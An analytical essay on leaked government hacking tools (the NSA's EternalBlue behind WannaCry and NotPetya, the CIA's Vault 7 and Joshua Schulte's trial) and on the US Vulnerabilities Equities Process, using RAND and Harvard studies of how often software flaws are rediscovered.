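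Some of the delay had technical causes. Certain hospital scanners had Windows XP built into them, and only the manufacturer could update it. Trusts that had merged were running many versions of Windows at once. Microsoft conceded in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published just after WannaCry, that updating could be "a formidable practical challenge" for many customers. But the National Audit Office pointed out that trusts had a simpler defence. They could have set their firewalls to protect them from the worm, even without the patch, and cut off the old scanners from the rest of the network.

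Few people outside the NSA could have known in March how urgent this update was. International Business Times UK reported that the agency warned Microsoft about the theft but chose not to tell the public. Ignorance was no longer an excuse after 14 April, when the exploit appeared online for anyone to download, and users still had four weeks to install the update before WannaCry.

Bossert argued that because the worm spread indiscriminately, the damage around the world reflected how good people's defences were. He said Russia and China were hit badly, while the United States suffered little damage.

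### How much of the harm came from the leak

WannaCry comes close to a natural experiment because its versions from February to April were nearly the same program as the May version, but without EternalBlue. They could spread only by using stolen passwords inside networks the attackers had already broken into, and they affected few victims. The May version had the exploit and reached hundreds of thousands of computers. If the FBI is right that the same people wrote all three versions, their skill can't have changed much in three months. The FBI agent who wrote the affidavit said the last version spread so fast and so far because of the exploit.

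The attackers may have worked from a security company's version of EternalBlue rather than the NSA's own files. On 9 May RiskSense published code that its staff had reverse-engineered from EternalBlue so that security testers could check their clients' computers. WannaCry appeared three days later, and the security company BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied at least part of RiskSense's code. American prosecutors accuse the same people of robbing a central bank, yet they seem to have waited for someone else to make the leaked exploit easier to use.

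Once Microsoft had released the patch, a skilled attacker could compare the updated software with the old version, find the flaw and write an exploit without any help from the Shadow Brokers. Somebody might well have done so eventually. But the NSA had taken almost a year to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and although the patch would have helped others find the flaw, they would still have needed to write a reliable exploit. RiskSense, which had the leaked exploit to study, published its version 25 days after the leak. Without the leak, every extra month an attacker needed would have given more people time to update.

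The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, calling WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security could have prevented. He was right that the NHS could have protected itself, but the leak was no less a cause, because the same hospitals had been just as careless in April, when the version without the exploit was going around. Poor security did hurt the NHS without the leaked NSA exploit. In October 2016 an unrelated ransomware attack on a single trust in Lincolnshire led to 2,800 cancelled appointments, whereas WannaCry caused cancellations at dozens of trusts in one week.

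Intruders had also used the leaked tools before WannaCry. Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reported that more than 400,000 computers had the NSA's DoublePulsar implant before WannaCry arrived, and that the worm reached many of them.

The leak's share of NotPetya's damage is much harder to judge. The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, without using any NSA tool. NotPetya then spread first with stolen passwords, using a technique that had been public since 2011, when a researcher released Mimikatz, a program showing that Windows left passwords in a computer's memory. A machine with every update installed could still be infected this way. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that NotPetya reached 200,000 computers "due to" the leaked flaw, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the exploits were a last resort.

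Even as a last resort, EternalBlue can matter a great deal in a large network. If the malware has no password that works on a certain server, it can use EternalBlue to get in as long as the server is unpatched. In that server's memory, it may find an administrator's password that opens hundreds of patched machines. Nobody has published a count of how often this happened, so nobody can say how many of NotPetya's victims would have escaped without the leak.

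The attackers would probably have done serious damage to Ukraine even without the leaked exploits. American prosecutors say the same GRU unit caused blackouts there in December 2015 and December 2016 by using its own malware against the power grid, before the Windows exploits were public. Most of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, and its entry route led straight there, so a version without EternalBlue could still have been among the worst attacks of the decade.

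If the leak is blamed for all of WannaCry's $4 billion in damage, its share of the two attacks' combined damage is between $4 billion and $14 billion, depending on how much of NotPetya's damage is also attributed to it. These figures are based on rough press totals. WannaCry would very likely have been a minor nuisance without the leak. The exploits most likely made NotPetya worse, but no one has measured by how much.

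### Microsoft's charge and the government's reply

Within days of WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of endangering the public by hoarding software flaws. He compared the theft of the NSA's exploits to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

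Officials replied that the attackers were to blame. On 15 May, according to a transcript at American Rhetoric, Bossert described the exploit as one part of a larger tool that the culprits had put together, and said the NSA had not built anything to hold data to ransom. He also told reporters that the United States was "extremely careful" with the flaws it knew about, probably more so than any other country (Fortune, 2017). When a reporter asked him in December how much the NSA was to blame for WannaCry, he answered, "No, not at all," but added that the government needed to protect its tools better. He said the government told software makers about almost 90 percent of the flaws it found.

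That percentage doesn't reflect how dangerous the flaws are. An agency could report nine minor flaws, keep one like EternalBlue and truthfully claim 90 percent. Bossert also said that the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability and "modified it into a weapon". But the Shadow Brokers had released a working exploit and software for running it, so most of the difficult work was already done. When another reporter asked whether the attack would have gone very differently without the leak, Bossert talked about the government's procedure for reporting flaws instead of answering.

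Bossert had a point about guilt, since somebody in North Korea or working for it decided to release the worm. But Smith was making a claim about cause, and both the evidence from WannaCry's earlier versions and the dates support him. The NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years. If it had told Microsoft early on, customers would have had years to install the patch instead of 59 days. Windows XP machines could have received it too, since Microsoft was still updating XP until April 2014.

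Microsoft had its own reasons to blame the NSA. The flaw was in Microsoft's product, and the company released a public patch for XP only after WannaCry had struck. Smith did accept that technology companies had the "first responsibility" for such problems, and he asked customers to keep their machines up to date. By December, Bossert was describing him as a partner who had joined the government in blaming North Korea.

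### EternalBlue after 2017

Other attackers were using the exploit before NotPetya appeared. On 18 May 2017 Check Point's researchers saw a new set of tools, EternalRocks, that combined four of the leaked exploits with DoublePulsar and two NSA programs for finding vulnerable machines. EternalRocks gave its operators control of a computer that they could use in later attacks.

The latest figure for machines still vulnerable to EternalBlue is "hundreds of thousands", which the New York Times reported in May 2019. The newspaper was covering an attack on Baltimore that had frozen thousands of the city's computers for nearly three weeks and disrupted house sales, water bills and health alerts. *Cities hijacked by tool stolen from the NSA*, Pulse Uganda's reprint of the story, cites security experts briefed on the case who said EternalBlue was a key component of the malware.

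Brian Krebs reported that the ransomware itself contained no trace of the exploit, which is good evidence against the newspaper's original claim. The intruders could still have used EternalBlue separately, to move around the city's network before they installed the ransomware, but no public evidence shows that they did. Baltimore is therefore a poor example of the harm the leak continued to cause.

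## Vault 7: the CIA's loss of its tools, 2016 to 2024

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's Windows tools, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. According to Fortune (2024), the documents described how the agency broke into iPhones and Android phones and how it had tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. An employee had copied the files more than ten months earlier. It was the largest data loss in the CIA's history, but it led to no attack comparable to WannaCry, mainly because WikiLeaks published very little that an attacker could run.

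### How the files got out

Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a developer at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking unit, and helped run one of its servers for a time. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the government's account of what he did there in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. In March 2016 his managers moved him to another branch because of a dispute with a colleague. The next month he used his administrator privileges to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on. The unit noticed, warned him, and ordered that developers' administrator privileges be transferred to another division.

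The lockout was incomplete. On 16 April administrators changed the password on one server but left Schulte's access key in place, so he could still log in, according to testimony in Southern District Reporters' *200212 Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020). He had also secretly opened an administrator session before he lost his privileges. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used that session to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the unit's archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped its drives on 5 May.

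The CIA had caught him misusing his access shortly before the theft. It revoked his privileges without checking that they were gone, and it had no system for monitoring what he did next.

### What the CIA found wrong

In October 2017 the CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force estimated that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages. The task force couldn't be more exact because the developers' network, DevLAN, recorded so little of its users' activity.

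Some of the failures were basic. Besides leaving activity unmonitored, the unit let users share administrator passwords, which makes it hard to tell from a log who did what. It had no effective controls on copying data to thumb drives and other removable media. It had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, which would have limited each developer to the ones they needed, and it left old data available to users indefinitely. The task force also criticised the unit for building tools without preparing "mitigation packages" in case they got out.

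The task force accepted that DevLAN was nevertheless certified and accredited, and that it met every CIA requirement at the time. Those requirements were inadequate because the agency let the units that ran such networks decide how far to police themselves, and no single officer had the power to make sure that all the agency's systems were secure.

Senator Ron Wyden, who released the task force's findings in June 2020, wrote that Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from federal cybersecurity requirements because it expected the agencies to exceed them. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* quotes him calling the exemption a mistake.

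The task force admitted that, with so little monitoring, the CIA might never have noticed if someone had stolen the tools for a foreign state. It recommended extra protection for zero-day exploits and hacking tools, including separate infrastructure and strict limits on who could use each one.

### Three trials

The FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his New York apartment in March 2017, the month WikiLeaks began publishing. Agents found images of child sexual abuse on his computer and arrested him over them in August. A grand jury added the espionage and hacking charges in June 2018, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*. While in jail awaiting trial, he used smuggled phones to set up encrypted email accounts and emailed a reporter classified information about the CIA's hacking unit.

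In March 2020 the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but couldn't agree on the main charges, so the judge declared a mistrial on those. He represented himself at the retrial in June 2022 and argued that investigators had picked him as the culprit and then worked backward. According to Courthouse News, he also told jurors that prosecutors had no hard forensic evidence against him. The jury convicted him on all nine counts in July. The judge later threw out one, for obstruction of justice, and upheld four for espionage and four for hacking. Another jury convicted him over the images in September 2023.

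On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, about 33 of them for the leak and related offences. Prosecutors had asked for life. *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, called the sentence the longest yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. Apart from Chelsea Manning's 35-year sentence from a military court, the next longest was 63 months.

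### Manuals instead of working tools

By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools. These came as user guides, training guides and internal notes, with a limited amount of source code (the text programmers write to create a program). The material came from two parts of DevLAN, one where developers shared notes and one where they stored code. The CIA's task force believed WikiLeaks had everything from both.

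It also concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older code, even though the folder held newer versions that were easier to use.

What WikiLeaks published is weak evidence of what it had, because it may have held files back. emptywheel argues that the files WikiLeaks has withheld over the years mattered far more than those it released, and that it may have shared some of them selectively. But the trial evidence fits the task force's conclusion. According to another emptywheel post, which a reader quoted under Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020), Schulte tried to confirm that 1 terabyte of data had transferred properly before he wiped his drives. A folder of several terabytes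 would not have fitted into 1 terabyte unless he had compressed it heavily.

The first Vault 7 documents mostly contained descriptions, so anyone who downloaded them would have had to write the exploits themselves, whereas the NSA's Windows tools released in April 2017 included working exploits and a program to run them. The CIA's tools also seem less suited to a mass attack. Some were for operations in which a person with access to the target's network helped the hackers. Fortune (2017) reported that the tools Symantec had seen in use opened back doors and copied files but destroyed nothing.

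### WikiLeaks and the software makers

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, promised software makers "exclusive access" to some technical details so that they could issue fixes, according to Computing's *Wikileaks attaches strings to promise to disclose security flaws*. He then emailed Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, asking them to accept a list of conditions before they saw anything. One of Motherboard's sources said these included a 90-day deadline for issuing a patch. The companies were unsure what to do, because the documents were highly classified and they suspected that the Russian government might have supplied them. At two of the companies, lawyers were holding up the matter.

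The CIA had to assume that its tools were compromised, so it could have given the makers the same details itself. By mid-March it had apparently not contacted them, and it declined to say whether it would. The NSA had known of its own loss in time to warn Microsoft, most likely weeks before publication, but the CIA had no such advance notice and no plan ready.

The makers therefore had to work from the documents. Cisco's researchers studied them and found a critical flaw in the company's network switches, which connect the computers in an organisation. The Hacker News (2017) reported that more than 300 models had it. CERT-EU's *Critical Cisco CMP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2017), a notice from the EU institutions' computer security team, warned of the flaw on 21 March. It did not announce a fix until 11 May, so attackers could read about the flaw for seven weeks before the switches'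 owners could patch it.

The router company MikroTik responded faster. The documents mentioned ChimayRed, a CIA exploit that attacked its routers through the web page their owners use to configure them. MikroTik's *Statement on Vault 7 document release* (2017) said the company had only the documents' text to work from and had not seen any affected devices, but it released a fix on 9 March, two days after WikiLeaks published. In November it was still waiting for WikiLeaks to provide any of the tools.

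### The router flaw in other hands

An outsider later published a working version of ChimayRed. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2017-20149*, a catalogue entry for the flaw, dates attacks on it to mid-2017 and later. On 25 March 2018, a new version of Hajime, a network of hijacked devices, began using the flaw to spread by itself from router to router. 360 Netlab's *Quick summary about the Port 8291 scan* (2018) counted 861,131 internet addresses searching for MikroTik routers in under three days. That figure greatly overstates the number of infected routers, because devices can change address and other makes of hijacked device were searching too. Hajime was fairly harmless. According to Radware's *Hajime Botnet Makes a Comeback With Massive Scan for MikroTik Routers* (2018), it had almost never used the devices it captured for anything except finding more.

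VPNFilter, which became public that May, was more serious. Cisco Talos estimated in *New VPNFilter malware targets at least 500K networking devices* that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. The devices came from five manufacturers, so the CIA's exploit can explain only some of the infections. But MikroTik said in *Web service vulnerability* (2018) that it was "highly certain" the attackers had reached its routers through the ChimayRed flaw.

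CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has since attributed an apparent replacement for VPNFilter to Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group it also blames for NotPetya. If Sandworm was behind VPNFilter too, the same group used flaws from both the NSA's and the CIA's collections.

| | EternalBlue (NSA) | ChimayRed (CIA) |
|---|---|---|
| What the leak contained | A working exploit and a program to run it | Notes that mentioned the exploit |
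| When the maker issued a patch | 31 days before publication | 2 days after publication |
| Worm-like outbreak | WannaCry, 28 days after publication | Hajime, 383 days after publication |

WikiLeaks probably protected people by holding back the exploits, even though its conditions also made the makers' work harder. No fix for ChimayRed existed when the documents came out, so judging by patches alone, it should have been the more dangerous leak. But Hajime didn't begin using it until more than a year later, when careful owners had long since updated their routers. The missing code is probably the main reason ChimayRed was less dangerous, but MikroTik's home routers also came with a firewall that blocked the attack, and a flaw in Windows gives an attacker many more targets.

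### Hive, five years on

WikiLeaks was less cautious in November 2017, when it released the source code of Hive, a CIA malware suite that works on several kinds of machine. On 21 October 2022 a decoy computer run by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 caught a program adapted from that code. None of the antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. Turing and Wang named the program xdr33. In *警惕:魔改后的CIA攻击套件Hive进入黑灰产领域* (a warning that a modified Hive had reached the criminal underground), they said it was the first Hive variant they had caught in real use. It collected sensitive information and gave intruders a foothold for further attacks.

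The attackers had obtained only an implant from Hive, and they got xdr33 onto machines through a flaw in products made by F5, a networking company. No single patch could end the threat from Hive, because attackers can keep pairing the implant with new exploits for as long as antivirus products fail to recognise it.

### The spying operations exposed

The documents were more immediately useful to people investigating old break-ins. In April 2017, a month after the first release, Symantec's *Longhorn* matched them to a hacking group that had attacked at least 40 targets in 16 countries. The group's tools closely followed the development dates and technical specifications in the documents, and used some of the same encryption methods. Sheridan (2017) reported that the group had been active since at least 2011, with some signs of activity from 2007.

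The targets were in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and Africa, in sectors such as telecommunications, energy and aerospace. Some were in countries allied with the United States. Fortune reported that one American computer was also infected, probably by accident, and that the infection was gone within hours.

Any government or company that had kept traces of an unexplained intrusion could now make the same comparison, and such work went on for years. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists a 2019 report by the Chinese security company Qianxin on "the CIA's cyber arsenal".

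This helps explain why people disagree so much about the damage. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leaks "largely inconsequential" because most were manuals for old tools. At the trial, a former CIA deputy director called them a "digital Pearl Harbor". Prosecutors said the leaks had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, but they gave no breakdown and had a reason to stress the harm, since they wanted a life sentence. A manual for an old tool is little use to a criminal, but a foreign government can use one to work out who broke into its network. The Washington Post, which Schneier quotes, reported that the CIA had to shut down some operations.

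### The three measures for Vault 7

The detection lag is clearer for the CIA's tools than for any of the NSA's. The theft took place on 20 April 2016, and WikiLeaks made its announcement 321 days later, on 7 March 2017. The exposure window for ChimayRed was still open in May 2018, more than a year after MikroTik released its patch.

Containment time is harder to establish because the agency has not said when it made each tool. Containment of some tools had already ended before Schulte copied anything. By April 2017 Symantec had been protecting its customers from Longhorn's tools for three years, so the company had presumably obtained samples from infected machines. No public evidence shows whether the CIA knew this.

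## The dispute over stockpiling and the measurements of how long secrets last

The leaks of 2016 and 2017 set off a public argument about whether governments should keep software flaws secret. Much of that argument depends on how likely other people are to find the same flaws, which hardly anyone had measured until research teams at RAND and Harvard published estimates in 2017. Neither team's estimates covered the chance that someone would steal or leak a whole collection of flaws, as had just happened to the NSA and the CIA.

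### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has used software flaws to break into computers since at least the 1990s. Until 2010 its agencies had no shared procedure for deciding which flaws to report, according to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016). The NSA had its own review, which weighed the intelligence it stood to gain or lose. In 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The "equities" are the competing interests of agencies that break into computers and agencies that protect them.

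For several years most agencies didn't follow the review process. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that its decisions weren't reaching the White House's National Security Council. The journalist Kim Zetter reported his account in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

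The public learned of the VEP in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that many websites used. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied it. To support the denial, the office revealed that the government had a procedure for handling such flaws, which favored reporting them to the software's maker.

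An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. The review board includes the CIA, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, along with the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. If the members can't agree, they vote.

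If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision a year later, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a revised charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The Washington Times (2017) connected the release to growing concern about lost hacking tools. The earlier charter had emphasised the government's own interests. The revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first. Under it, the government should disclose a flaw unless it has a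 "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

Nobody outside the government knows how the board decides what counts as overriding. It considers whether a flaw endangers critical infrastructure or the general public, but Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter there is no reliable formula for judging this. Even Microsoft struggles, she said, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines, and it doesn't know how many.

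The VEP also has two large exceptions. Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. They only have to report how many they left out. As Zero Day points out, sellers want a non-disclosure agreement when they hope to sell the same flaw to other customers. The first exception therefore covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have already.

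Most of the VEP is policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. Only the duty to report to Congress's intelligence committees is set by law.

### What the published counts show

Tom Bossert claimed in 2017 that the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the flaws it found. In November 2015, the Lincoln Daily News had carried a report in which the NSA gave a similar figure, more than 91 percent, for flaws that had gone through its internal review. A former White House official objected that the NSA hadn't said when it told the makers about the flaws. He thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of them to gather intelligence.

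The first official count partly supports him. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had reviewed ten of them in earlier years and decided to keep them secret, so a flaw can evidently count as disclosed even after agencies have had a year or more to use it.

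The government has not published how many flaws it kept in 2023. If agencies still disclosed 90 percent of the new flaws they reviewed, the 29 they disclosed that year would mean they reviewed about 32 and kept three. At that rate, the ten older flaws they also disclosed in 2023 would have taken more than three years to accumulate. Either agencies disclosed an unusual number of older flaws that year, or they initially keep more than a tenth of what they review.

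Healey tried to estimate the size of the stockpile from interviews, budgets and public documents. At a hacking conference in 2016, he said the NSA probably held dozens of zero-days, while most of the audience had guessed hundreds. Fortune (2016) reported that the result had shocked Healey too, and that he had "moderate confidence" in it. Even if he was right, a stockpile of a few dozen can do a lot of damage if it includes an exploit like EternalBlue.

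The 2023 appendix is a single page. The law also requires a count of how many disclosed flaws the makers have patched, but the intelligence agencies don't collect this. Reports going back to 2018 should be public, but only this one was available when Zero Day wrote about it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public still can't tell how often agencies that want to exploit a flaw outvote those that want it fixed.

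Some disclosures have been important. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw, which Microsoft patched. The agency won praise for a change of culture, although OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* expressed doubt that one case showed much about the process as a whole.

In July 2026 the White House added a separate programme, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to collect reports of flaws from government and industry and coordinate repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it can't order companies to fix anything, and the administration has not said which agency will run it or how it will protect sensitive data. The lack of a stated plan for protecting the data matters because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing.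 Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle helps with flaws that someone has decided to report. The VEP still governs the harder decision of which flaws to keep. In September 2026 Healey, who had defended the VEP, joined Daniel in calling for changes to it because they expect AI to produce a flood of new flaws (Healey and Daniel, *After the Flood*).

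### The case for keeping flaws

An intelligence agency can't use a flaw to spy on a target that has already patched it. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the 2017 charter, argued that agencies needed some secret flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected. He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital government responsibility (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

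Disclosure has other drawbacks. The agency loses the work it put into the exploit, and a report to the maker may reveal something about how and where the agency operates. Dave Aitel, a former NSA scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for the NSA's British counterpart, argued that the VEP was ill-equipped to judge such questions, which they called "a miasma of technical and operational dilemmas". In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they also said there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies were using the same zero-days as American ones. If the stockpiles don't overlap, reporting a flaw that American agencies use doesn't deprive Russian or Chinese agencies of any of theirs.

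*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, describes an argument for stockpiling. If different people seldom find the same flaw, keeping one secret looks fairly safe under either of two explanations. Software may have so many flaws that each searcher finds different ones, in which case patching one protects people only slightly. Or serious flaws may be very hard to find, in which case a rival probably won't find the one the agency is keeping.

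### The case for telling the makers

Opponents of stockpiling point out that everyone runs the same software, so a flaw kept for spying abroad also leaves hospitals at home exposed. Rediscovery may be rare, but it can do enormous damage, and the hospitals had no say in the risk. Ablon and Bogart write that, on this view, an agency should keep a flaw only if it is confident that nobody else will find it.

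No agency could honestly claim such confidence about many flaws, so the standard would in practice require giving up most of the stockpile.

Theft is a stronger objection to stockpiling because it doesn't depend on anyone else finding the flaw. The argument that patching one flaw hardly helps also looks weak after WannaCry. Windows surely had other serious flaws in early 2017, but WannaCry's makers apparently didn't find one to use before they got EternalBlue from the leak.

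The theft argument means that measuring how rarely others rediscover flaws, however accurately, can't settle whether an agency should keep one, though it doesn't show that an agency never should.

### RAND's private collection

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. They gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY. According to Lawfare, the data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's work was for the grey market, where governments are the customers.

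Ablon and Bogart checked whether each flaw had become public by 1 March 2016, and more than half had not. This makes the average lifetime hard to calculate, because a flaw that is still secret after six years might stay secret for another month or another decade. Leaving such flaws out would make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts the years each flaw has stayed secret so far without assuming when it will become public.

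The 127 exploits in that analysis had an estimated average life of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. A quarter didn't last 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. The researchers found no feature, such as the type of flaw or the system it affected, that reliably predicted a long life, though with so few cases they might have missed one.

"Zero Days, Thousands of Nights" also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws. The share depends on the time between checks. If the owner of a stockpile removes publicly known flaws once a year, a typical check finds that about 5.7 percent have become public since the last one. With a check every 90 days, the figure is 0.87 percent. With all 14 years of data treated as one period, it was 40 percent.

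The 6.9 years and the 5.7 percent, often quoted together, don't fit one simple model. If flaws stopped being secret at a steady 5.7 percent a year, about 92 percent would still be secret after 18 months, rather than the estimated 75 percent, and their average life would be about 17 years, rather than 6.9. Part of the explanation is that rediscovery often happened within the first year, according to Ablon and Bogart, so a new flaw is at greater risk than one that has already lasted five. Another part may be that flaws can stop being secret without an outsider finding them, for instance when the group publishes one itself.

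The 5.7 percent is also a median of yearly figures that varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the median. Flaws the group found after 2008 became public faster than older ones. Anyone who applies the figure to a stockpile in 2026 is assuming that the typical yearly rate from before 2016 still holds.

A bigger objection is that the data came from one group. BUSBY's researchers may have been unusually good at finding flaws that others overlook, or they may have preferred obscure products. The exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which supports this worry. That figure is more relevant to an agency that buys from the same market, as the CIA did for some of its iPhone exploits.

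BUSBY's records also show that the group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit once it had a suitable flaw. If a rival rediscovers a flaw, the agency that has been keeping it secret may have only a few weeks before the rival can attack with it.

### Duplicate reports in public bug records

In *Taking Stock*, the Harvard team (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records instead. When two people report the same flaw, the maker usually marks one report as a duplicate or credits both people, so the team counted the flaws with reports from at least two independent finders. In one case, a volunteer reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser on 3 February 2011, and a Microsoft employee reported it eleven days later.

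Their data covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. Overall, a second party also found 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14 percent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent for Google's Android phone software (77 of 352). In the encryption software OpenSSL, a second party found only two of 57 flaws. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, had gone unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other.

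These figures come from the revised paper of October 2017. The original July version relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person sending in several reports. The team went back through the records by hand, counted only duplicates from different finders, and limited Chrome to the version that ordinary people use. The rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points each. The team also removed a thought experiment about flaws held by the intelligence agencies.

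The revision made the count more trustworthy without changing the broad result, but it left some debatable choices. When an outsider reports a flaw that Google's testing system also found, the system counts as a finder, even though Google built it to search its own product. Herr and colleagues reply that attackers can use similar automatic tools, so others may also find the flaws these tools can find. That seems reasonable, but it makes the result depend partly on how hard Google searches.

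The study also has a large gap in its coverage. The team asked Apple, Microsoft and Cisco for records and couldn't get them, so the study has no data on Windows, iPhones or Cisco's firewalls, all of which the NSA or CIA had exploits for. For Android, a Google employee matched records from an internal database, so outsiders can't fully repeat that part of the work.

### Why the two results differ

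The two studies have different definitions of rediscovery.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flaws | One private group's, mostly found in order to exploit them | Flaws that people reported to the maker |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and makes it public | A second person reports it, or the maker finds it too |
| How long each flaw is in view | Up to 14 years | From the first report until the flaw becomes public |
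| Main result | About 5.7% in a typical year | 12.7% overall |

The least obvious difference between the studies is the period over which they count rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could observe most flaws only until the maker announced them, because after that nobody has much reason to report them again. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues compare their rates with RAND's yearly figure, but their rates are shares of flaws that got a second report during a window that varies from flaw to flaw. It would therefore be a mistake to divide their 12.7 percent by RAND's 5.7 percent and conclude that rediscovery is twice as common as RAND thought.

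The people searching for flaws also differ. Companies pay rewards for reported flaws, so many researchers examine the same popular products, often with the same tools and at about the same time, which raises the Harvard rate. A group like BUSBY wants flaws that will last, so it has a reason to look where others don't, which lowers the RAND rate. An intelligence agency's habits are probably closer to BUSBY's, though EternalBlue exploited a flaw in one of the most widely used and closely studied products.

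Herr and colleagues collected earlier estimates, which also varied with the data. A study of Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found that just under 8 percent credited more than one finder. Another study, from 2013, put the rate for Chrome at 4.6 percent.

Neither study could measure how often a rival government finds a flaw that an American agency has stockpiled and keeps it secret. Both sides of the policy argument want to know this most. The rediscoveries that the studies did count usually lead to a patch, which is bad for the agency but good for everyone who uses the software. A secret rediscovery is more dangerous because it leads to no patch.

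The Shadow Brokers' leak gives limited evidence about a real stockpile. In a footnote, Herr and colleagues observe that, of five serious flaws in the leak, one had already been used by attackers and patched by the software's maker before the leak. They warn against reading much into a rate of 20 percent from so few cases. One in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 70 percent, so the warning is justified. The rate also covers the whole time the NSA had held the flaws, and nobody outside the agency knows how long that was.

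### A stockpile of 100 flaws

We can learn little about theft from a low rate of rediscovery, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws, and each has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, independently of the others. On average, the agency will lose about six in the first year. Each flaw has a 94.3 percent chance of surviving the year, so the chance that all 100 survive is 0.943^100, or about 0.3 percent. The agency is almost certain to lose at least one flaw, but it has a 95 percent chance of losing between two and ten, and it can plan for that by finding replacements.

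Now suppose nobody ever rediscovers a flaw, but each year there is a 5 percent chance that a thief copies the entire collection. The 5 percent is an assumption, chosen because it gives nearly the same average loss. The chance of getting through ten years without a theft is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the chance of losing everything at least once is about 40 percent.

| For 100 flaws, with no replacements | Rediscovery only | Theft only |
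|---|---|---|
| Average loss in the first year | 5.7 flaws | 5 flaws |
| Chance of losing none in the first year | 0.3% | 95% |
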